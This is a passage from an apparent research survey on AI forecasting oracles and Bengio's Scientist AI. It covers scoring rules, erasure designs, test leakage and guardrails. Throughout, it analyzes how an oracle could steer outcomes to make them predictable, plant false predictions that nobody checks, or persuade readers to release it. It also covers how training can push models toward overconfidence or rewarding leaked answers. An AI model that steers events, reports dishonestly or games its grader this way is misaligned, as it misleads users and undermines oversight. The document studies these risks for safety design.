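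Proper scoring rules for whole sets are hard to construct, so Heitzig doesn't score the reported set itself. A network predicts how likely success would be after each possible set is reported, and a separate program searches those predictions for the smallest self-consistent set. The grader then compares the network's prediction for the published set with the outcome. Heitzig leaves open whether the other predictions are accurate, because no outcome tests them.

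That gap allows the problem that Othman and Sandholm found, with possible reports in place of actions. A network could falsely predict that the startup would have an 85% chance of success if the oracle gave no answer. The search would then return a range from 85% to 90%, people would act on it, and the startup would succeed about 88% of the time. The network's expected squared error would be 0.11, compared with 0.15 after the honest range, and nobody would test the false prediction. Heitzig's safeguard is to let no training signal pass back through the search. That should prevent ordinary gradient training from reinforcing the false prediction, but not prevent a network from working out the strategy and using it to improve its score. Occasionally erasing the oracle's answer would help, because the grader could then check the prediction for when no answer is given.

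### Assumptions and observations compared

| Design | What it assumes | What the grader must observe |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional forecasts, paid by results | The listed actions capture every effect of the forecast, users take the best-looking one, and the gap between options is known | The action, the outcome and its value to the user |
| Conditional forecasts, graded on bias alone | A correct forecast exists | At least two outcomes for each action taken after the same forecast |
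| Competing forecasters | The listed actions capture every effect, and the rivals share their knowledge and really compete | The action and one outcome |
| A range fixed by a rule | The network can predict people's reactions to reports that nobody has published | The published range and one outcome |

Competition requires the least from the grader but the most from the forecasters. It suits one-off questions with a clear list of options, but only if developers can build rivals with equal knowledge. Grading on bias alone suits policies that many clinics or schools adopt at once. A range is most useful when nobody can list the possible actions, such as when thousands of investors will read a published forecast.

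Unlike the counterfactual oracle, all these designs let people read the answers before the grader scores them, so a message that persuaded readers to release the oracle could still earn it a reward. The theorems exclude this possibility by assuming that a forecast affects people only through its stated probabilities. A conditional forecast for eight actions, in whole percentages, can carry about 53 bits of information, far more than a choice from a short list.

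Operators could restore that protection by combining conditional forecasts with erasure. In an erased round, people would choose an action without seeing any forecast, and the grader would score the prediction for the action they took. The forecaster couldn't affect the choice, so a false forecast for an option could only worsen its score, and would do so whenever people took that option. If they took option A in 70% of erased rounds, the false 20% forecast would add 0.063 to the expected squared error in those rounds. However, if a hospital gave extra care mostly to its sickest patients, the forecaster would wrongly learn that extra care harms patients. To avoid that, the operators would have to choose at random in erased rounds among the actions they were willing to take.

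## Language models trained and tested on questions with known outcomes

In every design described so far, the grader has to wait for the outcome. Developers of forecasting language models usually avoid the wait by using questions whose outcomes they already know. For each question, they choose a date before the outcome and hide from the model everything that appeared after that date. The model states a probability, and a program scores it against the recorded outcome within seconds.

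Training on questions with known outcomes meets the no-influence condition without any erasures. Suppose developers ask in December whether a bank failed in June, and give the model only news from before May. The model's answer can't affect the outcome because June is over, so the model gets no reward for a message that would have frightened depositors. Each training question works like an erased round, but users lose no answers. Like a counterfactual oracle, the model learns to predict what happens when nobody reads its forecast. However, developers give up the guarantee that comes from choosing training cases at random, since old questions may differ from the ones people ask later.

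### What the training achieves

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a small reasoning model with 14 billion parameters on 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events, and about 100,000 more generated by a program. For each Polymarket question, they picked a random date between its opening and closing and gave the model news headlines from before that date. The reward was minus the squared error, or −1 if the answer contained no readable probability. The model saw the questions in date order, and only once each because a second pass taught it the outcomes themselves.

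The test used 1,265 questions with forecast dates after the last training question had closed. The model's average squared error fell from 0.215 to 0.190, with seven sampled forecasts combined per question. The error was 0.202 for OpenAI's much larger o1 model and 0.151 for Polymarket's own prices. In a simulation, the trained model's bets cost $433 and made a profit of $52, almost all of it on questions where the market price was between 40% and 60%. The simulated bets couldn't move the price, though real bets by a trusted forecaster might.

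A more recent study lets the model find its own evidence. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with 106 billion parameters, on 1,028 Polymarket events. The model forecast most events on several dates, which made 3,965 training tasks, and searched a news archive that contained only articles available by each date. The reward was again based on squared error, but Ye and colleagues add up the errors for all the possible answers to a question, so their scores are higher. Lower is still better:

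| Test | Before training | After training | Larger model for comparison | Equal chance for every answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,265 Polymarket questions | 0.215 | 0.190 | 0.202 (o1) | 0.25 |
| Forecast-Dojo, 230 events | 0.731 | 0.626 | 0.624 (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 0.771 |
| FutureX, 343 events | 0.612 | 0.528 | 0.497 (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 0.680 |

Ye and colleagues tested where the gain came from by giving the same readers the articles the model had collected before and after training. The readers' scores were only 0.011 to 0.016 better with the articles collected after training. When the trained and untrained models read the same articles, the trained one did better by about 0.06. Most of the improvement therefore came from better turning evidence into probabilities. On Forecast-Dojo, the trained model still did worse than the betting crowd.

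Some questions have names as answers, such as who will become Ukraine's next prime minister. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, generated about 52,000 of these from news articles. Their model gives a name and a probability *q*, and scores 1 − (1 − *q*)² if the name is right and −*q*² if it is wrong. Armstrong and O'Rourke's formula gives the same rule for the most likely outcome when *g*(*o*) = *o*². As before, the model maximises its expected score by naming the most likely answer and giving its true probability, and that expected score is the square of the probability.

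On hard questions, the model has little incentive under this reward to look for an answer. A name with a 5% chance of being right, reported with *q* = 0.05, has an expected score of 0.0025, while any name reported with *q* = 0 scores zero. Chandak and colleagues found that the model explored too little under this reward, so they combined it with a reward for accuracy. If a correct name adds one point, the expected score of the 5% guess rises to 0.0525. The extra point doesn't depend on *q*, so the model still does best by reporting the probability it believes.

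### A proper scoring rule that training makes improper

Turtel and colleagues also tried GRPO, a common training method that samples several answers to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The standard version divides each answer's difference from that average by the spread of scores in the group. Ye and colleagues prove that this division can change which probability the model is rewarded for reporting.

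Suppose the true chance of an event is *q*, and the sampled forecasts lie close together around *p*. For a yes-or-no question scored by squared error, their formula leads the model towards a probability with odds of about

[*q*/(1 − *q*)] × [*p*/(1 − *p*)].

If *q* and *p* are both 90%, the forecasts are already honest, with odds of 9 to 1, but training now pushes them toward 81 to 1, or 98.8%. With forecasts near 90%, the scores are spread nine times as widely when the event doesn't happen as when it does. Dividing by the spread removes most of the extra penalty that overconfident forecasts receive when the event doesn't happen.

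The results of Turtel and colleagues fit this explanation. The model put 39.3% of its forecasts in the top or bottom tenth of the scale with the division, compared with 7.9% without it. Ye and colleagues likewise found that the division made the probabilities worse but hardly affected how often the answer the model rated most likely was right, so a developer who checked only that accuracy would miss the problem.

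Even without this fault, the choice of scoring rule matters. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compares several proper rules as training rewards, using 965 test questions. An ideal forecaster would give the same answers whether trained on squared error or a logarithmic score, but the trained models differed. The one trained on squared error had the lowest squared error, while the one trained on a logarithmic score had the best logarithmic score and was the best calibrated, meaning its probabilities most closely matched how often events happened.

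### When published forecasts return as training questions

The no-influence condition can fail once people read a model's forecasts. Suppose a newspaper prints the model's forecast of a bank run, and the forecast helps determine whether the run happens. A year later, the developers add the question to the training set for their next model. The outcome is fixed by then, but because models from the same developer tend to give similar answers, it is not independent of what the new model is likely to say.

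In the earlier newspaper example, printing 90% makes the chance of a run 90%. A new model that answers 90% to that question has an expected squared error of 0.09, while one that answers 10% has an expected error of 0.73. If the newspaper had printed 10%, the two errors would be swapped. In both cases, training pushes the new model to repeat the old forecast, whether or not that forecast caused a panic. If each model's published forecasts shape the next model's training data, the forecasts drift towards a self-confirming forecast, as they would in the market of 26 companies.

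Developers could record which forecasts they publish and leave those questions out of training. But the remaining questions may be the ones nobody cared about, a selection problem like that of the hospital that learns only from patients whose doctors ignored the risk score. A better method, which is a form of erasure, is to withhold a random sample of forecasts until the outcomes are known and train only on those.

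In *FutureWorld*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a training system that comes close to this. Each day, the system selects about 500 questions about the next day from roughly 2,000 candidates. One question might be whether the highest temperature in Dallas will fall within a certain range. At 20:00, a language model receives the questions, searches the web and gives its probabilities, which the system stores. At 20:30 the next day, the system looks up the outcomes, calculates the rewards and updates the model. Three open models improved over successive rounds.

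Han and colleagues' setup is Armstrong and O'Rourke's automatic grader applied to a language model, without the random draw. The model answers before the outcomes occur, so its forecasts could influence them. The no-influence condition holds if nobody reads the forecasts for a day, but fails if someone publishes or trades on them overnight. Asking only about the next day keeps the delay between forecast and outcome short, but it excludes most of the questions people would want an oracle to answer.

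### How later facts leak into historical tests

A model tested on past events can receive information about their outcomes. This differs from the leaks described earlier, in which information about the oracle's answer reached the world. The model can't use this information to influence the events, but it can make the test score meaningless. In training, such a leak rewards the model for finding the answer instead of forecasting it.

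The choice of questions can give the answer away. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, imagine a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. If a model knows that someone is grading the answer in 2025, it can work out that the answer is no, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. The researchers found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one earlier dataset and 10% in another had this kind of flaw. Questions generated from news reports can be even more revealing. One asked whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024, which hardly anyone would think to ask unless it had happened.

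Search engines are another source of leaks. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, took 393 questions from Metaculus and told Google to return only pages from before each question opened. For 41% of the questions, at least one page directly revealed the answer. On DuckDuckGo the figure was 55%. Some sites had updated old pages without changing the publication date. One article was from 2016, but a list of related stories beside it mentioned a missile launch in 2023.

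El Lahib and colleagues then measured how much these pages helped a model on 93 questions from 2025. With only clean pages, the model's average squared error was 0.242, little better than answering 50% every time. With pages that strongly hinted at or revealed the answer, it was 0.108. They chose these questions because each had at least one revealing page, so the gap overstates the average effect of such leaks on a historical test.

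Filters reduce leaks of later facts but don't eliminate them. *OracleProto* (2026) reports that 1.37% of 10,000 search results still contained later facts after filtering. If these leaks were spread evenly and independently, a model that read 50 results per question would see at least one leak on about half the questions. Chandak and colleagues use a fixed archive of news instead of a live search engine. They also remove hints from the wording of their questions, and found that without this step training made the model worse at forecasting.

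The model may also have learned the outcome before the test began. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) observes that instructing a model to ignore everything after a certain date doesn't work, because models can't reliably identify when they learned something. Even a partial memory can greatly reduce the measured error. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, model a leak as moving a forecast a fraction *w* of the way towards the true outcome, which removes 1 − (1 − *w*)² of the squared error. Suppose that, without the leak, a model would have given a 40% chance to an event that happened. A memory that moves the forecast halfway to 100% makes it 70%, which cuts the squared error by three quarters, from 0.36 to 0.09.

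Researchers often check for leakage by comparing a model's scores before and after its training cutoff, the date when its training data ends. Zhang and Stadie applied a similar comparison to five leading models, using only questions that were settled after their cutoffs. Four of the five did better on the older questions, which suggested leakage, although none could have memorised an outcome. A model's training data is more informative about the period just after the cutoff than about later months. Zhang and Stadie recommend looking for a sudden jump in error at the cutoff, or comparing the model with a similar one that has an earlier cutoff. Using the first method, they found no significant leakage at the cutoff in five models that had failed the usual check.

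### Live tests and the comparison with experts

A live test asks about events that haven't happened, so the answer can't be on a web page or in a model's memory, but the results take time to arrive. On ForecastBench, a benchmark that adds new questions continually, a system has to wait 50 days to appear on the main leaderboard. Metaculus ran a tournament in early 2026 in which 173 AI systems forecast 297 questions about events between January and May. Wilson's *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (2026), which analyzes that tournament, came out on 2 September, nearly eight months after it began, when developers already had newer models.

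In the latest live results, the best AI systems forecast about as well as expert humans. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. The top system, from Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, as were systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system was also the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions from prediction markets.

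The superforecasters in that comparison last made forecasts in 2024, and the Forecasting Research Institute uses a statistical method to compare them with AI systems that answered different questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems keep improving while the human record is not updated. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result, but the institute itself says the method becomes less reliable over time. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

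Metaculus avoids this problem by giving humans and AI systems the same questions at the same time. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 1 December 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by an average of 0.26 points per question, a difference that was far from statistically significant. The professionals' lead had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Still, four of the ten professionals individually ranked above every AI system in the 2026 tournament.

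Live tests also have weaknesses. Paleka and colleagues point out that a system can copy the current market price and so match the human crowd's accuracy without any forecasting skill. Outcomes can also depend on one another. Suppose 100 questions all depend on an election that either of two candidates is equally likely to win. An honest forecaster answers 50% each time and gets an average squared error of 0.25. A gambler who answers as if one candidate were certain to win gets either 0 or 1. Among ten gamblers who choose independently, the chance that at least one gets a perfect score is 99.9%. A developer who picks the system with the best score could therefore end up with a gambler, even though a proper scoring rule rewards honesty on average.

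Success on ordinary questions may not carry over to other kinds of question. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, says that leading human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. One of his examples is a forecast from the summer of 2026 that gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, which are famous problems in mathematics, by the end of the year. Alexander also reports that about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found AI systems significantly worse at conditional forecasts than at ordinary ones. The experts he consulted thought that AI systems were gradually getting better at conditional forecasts but were still worse at them than top superforecasters. Several of the designs that keep answers correct after people act on them depend on conditional forecasts.

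### No test of steering

These results don't show whether a model would use its forecasts to influence events. In historical tests, the events are already over, so forecasts can't affect them. A model that would influence events to improve its score has the same best answer as an honest model until people start acting on the forecasts.

Live tests could in principle reveal whether forecasts steer outcomes, but the current ones aren't designed for it. They record a forecast and an outcome without randomly choosing which forecasts people may read. If a public forecast of a bank run comes true, the score doesn't show whether the forecast anticipated the run or caused it. This matters more when a forecaster is very accurate, since people are more likely to act on its predictions.

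Searches up to early December 2026 found no experiment that randomly erased a language model's forecasts or tested whether the model favours self-confirming ones. The nearest evidence comes from other settings. Armstrong used very simple learners, and Hudson trained small networks to advise a simulated user. Naito and Shirado studied how people respond to predictions that were presented as an AI system's but had been fixed in advance.

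A direct test would need outcomes that depend on forecasts in a known way. Researchers could describe the invented bank to a language model and train it on the results of its own announcements. If it settled on announcing that a run was certain, it would be giving up accuracy to make the outcome more predictable. Training a second copy only on rounds in which nobody read its forecast would show whether erasure prevents this.

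A more realistic test could use a strategy game. Alexander describes a project at the Forecasting Research Institute that uses Freeciv, a free version of *Civilization*, to study conditional and causal forecasts. Researchers can reload a saved game as many times as they like, changing one thing each time before playing on. They could use the same method to test steering by showing players a model's forecast in some replays and hiding it in others.

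## Scientist AI: a predictor trained without any stake in outcomes

Training on past questions meets the no-influence condition because the outcomes are already fixed. Scientist AI, a research programme led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, bases a whole system on this. Its developers plan to train a predictor on a fixed body of records and keep any consequences of its answers out of the training. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, Bengio says the aim is to make AI safe by building honesty into it. He says this requires changing only the training objective and the way developers process the data.

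### A question that assumes the answer is deleted

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system with two parts. A world model generates theories that could explain the data, and an inference machine uses those theories to estimate the probability of any answer to a question. The system keeps no memory between questions, so it can't carry a plan from one to the next.

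The Scientist AI proposal uses an idea from the counterfactual oracle for questions whose answers might affect events. Users ask how likely an event would be if the answer had no influence, for instance because someone deleted it immediately. A second copy of the system then estimates whether showing people the answer would cause harm.

Unlike in that design, the deletion here is only a premise in the question, so users lose no answers. But the premise can leave the correct answer undefined. The chance of a bank run given a deletion is the chance of both divided by the chance of a deletion. If the records imply that nobody ever deletes an answer, this is zero divided by zero, and any number fits. A system with several equally correct answers could choose the one whose effects it preferred, so Bengio and colleagues would reject questions with impossible or extremely improbable premises. Actually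 deleting some answers avoids the problem, because the records then contain examples of deletions.

### Claims and observations

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, sets out the 2026 design, which begins with the training data. Bengio founded the nonprofit LawZero to develop the system. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* explains that a language model first learns which words follow a piece of text, whereas the Predictor learns how likely a statement is to be true. People wrote most of the available text, often to persuade or deceive someone, and a model that learns to imitate them may pick up their goals.

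Bengio and colleagues want a program to mark every record as either an observation or a claim. Observations are direct measurements, the results of computations, and proven statements. Almost everything else is a claim, stored with its source and date. For example, the Flat Earth Society's statement that the Earth constantly accelerates upward becomes a record that the society said so in 2025, which is true even though the statement itself is false.

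When a record contains a claim, the training must consider the truth of the claim as one possible explanation for why someone made it. Suppose a bank has a 10% chance of being insolvent. A newspaper would report insolvency 80% of the time if it were true and 5% of the time if it were false. After one report, the chance of insolvency is

0.1 × 0.8 / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 64%.

A second, independent report raises the chance that the claim is true from 64% to 97%. If the second newspaper only copied the first, the chance stays at 64%, although a system that imitated text would have seen the claim twice.

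The 64% is a Bayesian posterior, the probability from combining a starting estimate (the prior) with the evidence. The Predictor should approximate the posterior for every statement, given all the records. Its prior gives higher probability to theories with shorter descriptions. In the 2025 version, each extra bit of description halves a theory's prior probability, so a theory that needs ten more bits to include a hidden agenda starts out 1,024 times less likely than the same theory without one.

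Nobody can calculate this posterior exactly for a realistic set of records. The 2025 plan is to train a neural network to generate theories in proportion to their prior probability multiplied by how well they fit the data. This requires only comparisons between theories, but the network may never try a good theory. The 2026 paper requires a training loss that reaches zero only at the posterior, but does not specify one. A second network, the Explainer, suggests intermediate statements that might bear on a question. The Predictor estimates the probabilities of these statements and can average over them. Users can read the statements as an explanation of the answer.

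Throughout training, developers must not reward or select a version of the Predictor based on what would happen if people used its answers. This rules out even choosing between saved versions by checking which was more accurate after release. The Predictor is supposed to have no goals, whereas a myopic oracle still has the goal of scoring well in the current episode.

### The model's own answer as an intervention

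The Predictor must still be able to forecast what its answers will do. Suppose a newspaper plans to print its forecast of a 90% chance of a bank run. If the Predictor treated that forecast as evidence, it might infer that the bank's accounts were already bad, since it would otherwise have given a lower number. Bengio and colleagues require it to treat the forecast as an intervention, a number that someone has set from outside. Printing the number can frighten depositors tomorrow, but it can't change yesterday's accounts. The Predictor's estimate is written

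Q(run | do(answer = *q*)),

where "do" marks the intervention and *q* is the number the newspaper prints.

This removes the reward for making the world predictable. An outcome-graded oracle with readers can improve its score by choosing an answer that makes the outcome less variable. The Predictor has to report the chance of a run that would follow each *q*, but it doesn't choose *q*. In the earlier newspaper example, printing 100% leads to a 94.6% chance of a run, so the correct response to *q* = 100% is 94.6%. If the training loss were the squared distance between the Predictor's response and the posterior's, the loss could be zero for every *q*, however variable the outcome, so frightening the depositors would no longer improve the score.

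Somebody still has to decide what to print. A forecast stays correct after publication if

*q* = Q(run | do(answer = *q*)),

and in the newspaper example 10%, 60% and 90% all qualify. Bengio and colleagues leave the choice to separate release code, which they call the Scaffold. It must follow explicit rules that people can audit, such as preferring the forecast with the lowest predicted risk of harm. Heitzig offers the smallest self-consistent set of probabilities as a rule that leaves less to judgement.

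If no forecast qualifies, the code can release the one that comes closest. In the epidemic example, where the government imposes distancing whenever the forecast is above 50%, even the closest forecast would be wrong by about 50 percentage points. It would be better to withhold it or to give a separate forecast for each policy.

### A guardrail that can withhold the answer

Before releasing an answer, the code uses the Predictor to estimate how likely a specified harm is if people receive the answer and if they don't. It withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by more than a set amount. This guardrail still uses a form of the 2025 question about a deleted answer, but only as a baseline.

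Suppose the harm is a bank run, and its chance is 25% if the newspaper prints nothing. That is odds of 1 to 3.

| Forecast printed | Chance of a run | Odds compared with printing nothing | Guardrail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | One third as high | Releases |
| 60% | 60% | 4.5 times as high | Withholds |
| 90% | 90% | 27 times as high | Withholds |

The system outputs 10%, which probably saves the bank. It has steered the outcome, but by a rule that people wrote and can inspect. The same power is harder to accept in an election where either of two forecasts would make itself come true, because whoever defines the harm could decide the winner. Bengio and colleagues call defining harm a very difficult normative question and leave it to the designers.

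Small risks can also add up. If each of 100 answers multiplied the odds of a disaster by 1.05 and the effects compounded, the chance of disaster would rise from 1% to 57%, even though a guardrail that allowed each answer to multiply the odds by up to 1.1 would pass every answer. The safety argument therefore needs the further assumption that the guarded system would stay within an acceptable total risk if its Predictor matched the posterior exactly.

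### What the safety theorem bounds

A trained Predictor will only approximate the posterior, and the guardrail relies on its estimates of harm. The main theorem concerns the chance that the Predictor's errors happen to let a serious harm through. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail, rather than never answering, raises the probability of the specified harm by more than a limit the designers set. They judge this risk by the posterior.

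The theorem groups Predictors by training loss, so that those in a group are about equally far from the posterior. It uses two quantities:

- *R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training, when the network's parameters are random.
- *C* is the largest factor by which training increases that share within a group.

At every step of training,

chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ *C* × *R*.

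After training, no group has a dangerous share above *C* × *R*, so the average over all groups can't exceed it either. The theorem also assumes that training never reaches a Predictor that had no chance of occurring at the start. If one in a billion Predictors in the worst group is dangerous, and training multiplies the share by at most 1,000, the bound is one in a million. If training could multiply it by a billion, the bound would be 100%, which is too high to be useful. The safety case therefore depends on the arguments that the initial dangerous share in the worst group and the multiplier are both small.

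The argument for a small *R* is that serious harm usually takes many coordinated mistakes. Bengio and colleagues imagine the Predictor checking the replies of a mental-health chatbot. To harm 100 initially healthy users, it might have to wrongly approve 100 critical replies to each of them. If 1% of Predictors made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

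The paper presents this as an illustration, and the result depends mostly on assuming independence. One false belief, such as that isolation helps anxious people, could produce thousands of wrong approvals. If 1% of Predictors held that belief, *R* could be close to 1%. The theorem doesn't assume independence, and the paper's appendix acknowledges that the rarity can disappear if the harmful errors lie in directions that the training loss hardly penalises. The paper's reply to the worry about shared errors is that a false belief would clash with other records, and training penalises such inconsistencies. How well this works would have to be measured.

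The argument for a small *C* is that training never receives a signal about which Predictors would cause harm. Bengio and colleagues express this as a symmetry, using a counter that moves one step left or right in each round. The chance of a step to the right equals the published forecast if that is between 25% and 75%, so every forecast in this range confirms itself. A predictor steering the counter towards 5 would forecast 75% whenever the counter was below 5. But swapping left and right doesn't change the game, so a predictor without a preference must give mirror-image forecasts at mirror-image positions, and 50% at zero, which rules out steering towards 5.

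The symmetry test doesn't rule out steering towards zero, because zero is its own mirror image. A predictor that forecast 25% at position 3 and 75% at position −3 would keep pulling the counter back towards zero and still pass. The formal requirement also applies to the training process, since a partly trained Predictor will usually break the symmetry by making uneven errors. Bengio and colleagues say the requirement is difficult to test from outside.

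Neither *R* nor *C* can be calculated directly in practice. Testers could search for dangerous Predictors among those with similar losses. Finding many would refute a claim that *R* is small, but finding none would not prove it. Random networks are very unlikely to predict as well as trained ones, so sampling them would reveal little about the groups that matter most.

### Mistakes, misuse and agents

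The theorem doesn't cover harm from honest mistakes. If the records contain no sign that a chemical is toxic, the posterior won't reflect the danger, and neither will a Predictor that matches it perfectly. This Predictor would still count as safe under the theorem, because the same posterior defines which Predictors are dangerous. A biased prior or a deliberately chosen set of records could cause similar problems.

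Misuse is excluded too. The 2025 paper warns that someone could turn the system into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do to reach a goal and then carrying out the answers. Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio, reports that Bengio has since extended the design and believes the same predictor can become a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. The July 2026 theorem covers a single Predictor. It leaves agents built on top of the Predictor and groups of interacting Predictors to later work, so it does not cover the hostile pairs of oracles described earlier.

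*Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* objects that even a harmless-looking question could lead people to build an agent. Asked how to cure cancer, the system might list steps that include building an AI agent to do it. The guardrail is meant to catch such an answer by predicting what would happen if people followed it. That works only if the Predictor can foresee the harm and the designers' definition of harm covers it.

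The same critic argues that good science requires seeking out information. Bengio and colleagues would have the system suggest the experiments most likely to distinguish between competing theories and let people decide which to run. This keeps the goal of learning in a visible part of the system, but it could be slower than letting an agent run the experiments.

A reader in the LessWrong discussion of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argues that a powerful system will probably form hypotheses about itself, and that something equivalent to persistent goals could arise wherever its world model differs from reality. The 2025 plan was to keep references to the system out of the questions. The 2026 design accepts the reader's premise about self-knowledge. It trains the Predictor to forecast the effects of its own answers, and relies on training to give it no reason to prefer one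 effect to another. Whether goals could still arise by accident depends on *C* and *R*.

Developers also need a way to get a model to report what it believes when they can't check the answer. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) points out that developers can reward true answers only about things they can observe, and that a model trained this way may still be dishonest about other things. Bengio and colleagues say their design solves this only in part. The Predictor has to assign probabilities to the statements in its explanations, and training penalises explanations that don't support their conclusions. A belief that the network can't express in words could escape this check. They argue that such a belief would be dangerous only if it led to coordinated errors about harm, which the theorem covers.

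Because of these gaps, *AI Safety* (2026) treats Scientist AI as one part of a larger system. The Predictor might estimate the effects of a software patch that an AI agent proposes to install, while independent verification and operational controls provide other safeguards.

### Compared with erasure

Both designs prevent an answer's effects from influencing how training judges it, but they do so at different points and need different things:

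| | Erasure | Scientist AI |
|---|---|---|
| What training compares the answer with | The outcome after nobody read the answer | The probability that the fixed records support |
| Answers that users lose | A random sample | Those that the guardrail withholds |
| Questions it can learn from | Those with an outcome that a program can record | Any clear statement, including some that nobody can check |
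| How it learns about changes | New graded rounds | News supplied with the question, or a new training run |
| What developers must get right | Secrecy, the random draw and the outcome source | The marking of records, the training loss and the definition of harm |

The grader in an erasure design can be very simple because the later outcome provides the right answer. Scientist AI has no such grader, so its training has to measure the distance from a posterior that nobody can calculate. But it can address questions that outcome grading can't, such as the most likely solution to the Fermi paradox, though users would have no later outcome to check the answer against.

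The Predictor's dataset is fixed, but a user can include today's news reports in the question after the marking program has separated claims from observations. A Predictor trained in June could therefore forecast a bank run in December. It would still rely on what it learned in June about how depositors behave, and the design assumes that future events will have the same kinds of causes as past ones. An oracle trained with erasures would eventually learn from its grades that depositors' behavior had changed, though in the earlier example people asked roughly 9,000 questions before the first relevant grade arrived.

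People's reactions to the Predictor are especially hard to learn from old records, because nobody has read its forecasts yet. Bengio and colleagues suggest creating small artificial situations in which forecasts affect outcomes and adding the results to the dataset. After release, developers can also record the forecasts' real effects and include them in the next training run. If those records show which forecast people read, the next Predictor can learn that a forecast helped cause a bank run, whereas a model trained only on the question and the outcome might learn to repeat the forecast.

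These records don't isolate the effect of publishing a forecast. The release code publishes some forecasts and withholds others for a reason, so the two groups of cases differ in other ways too. Random erasures, which would withhold a small random sample of forecasts, would show the effect of publication directly. The withheld forecasts would also provide a live test of accuracy that their content couldn't influence. By contrast, under the ban on selecting versions by their accuracy after release, developers can't use the most obvious evidence of which version forecasts best.

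### No working Predictor yet

The 2026 paper contains no experiments, and it lists requirements for marking records but gives no finished method. A program would have to process a body of text comparable to a language model's training data, and an error could mark someone's claim as an established fact. The full design also calls for training the Predictor from scratch, because a model that has already learned to imitate people may have picked up their goals. Bengio and colleagues say that adapting an existing language model could still provide evidence about whether the approach improves safety and reasoning.

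LawZero presented the safety case in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) as a new mathematical framework. On 10 November 2026, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* described the system as still under construction and reported that LawZero had started in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers. A limited search up to early December found no results from a trained Predictor. According to Wiblin, critics doubt the approach would be as technically solid in practice as in theory, and they worry that it will arrive too late to matter because leading AI systems are advancing quickly and are expensive to match. Bengio replies that the new design need not cost more than current ones and that developers could build it in stages.
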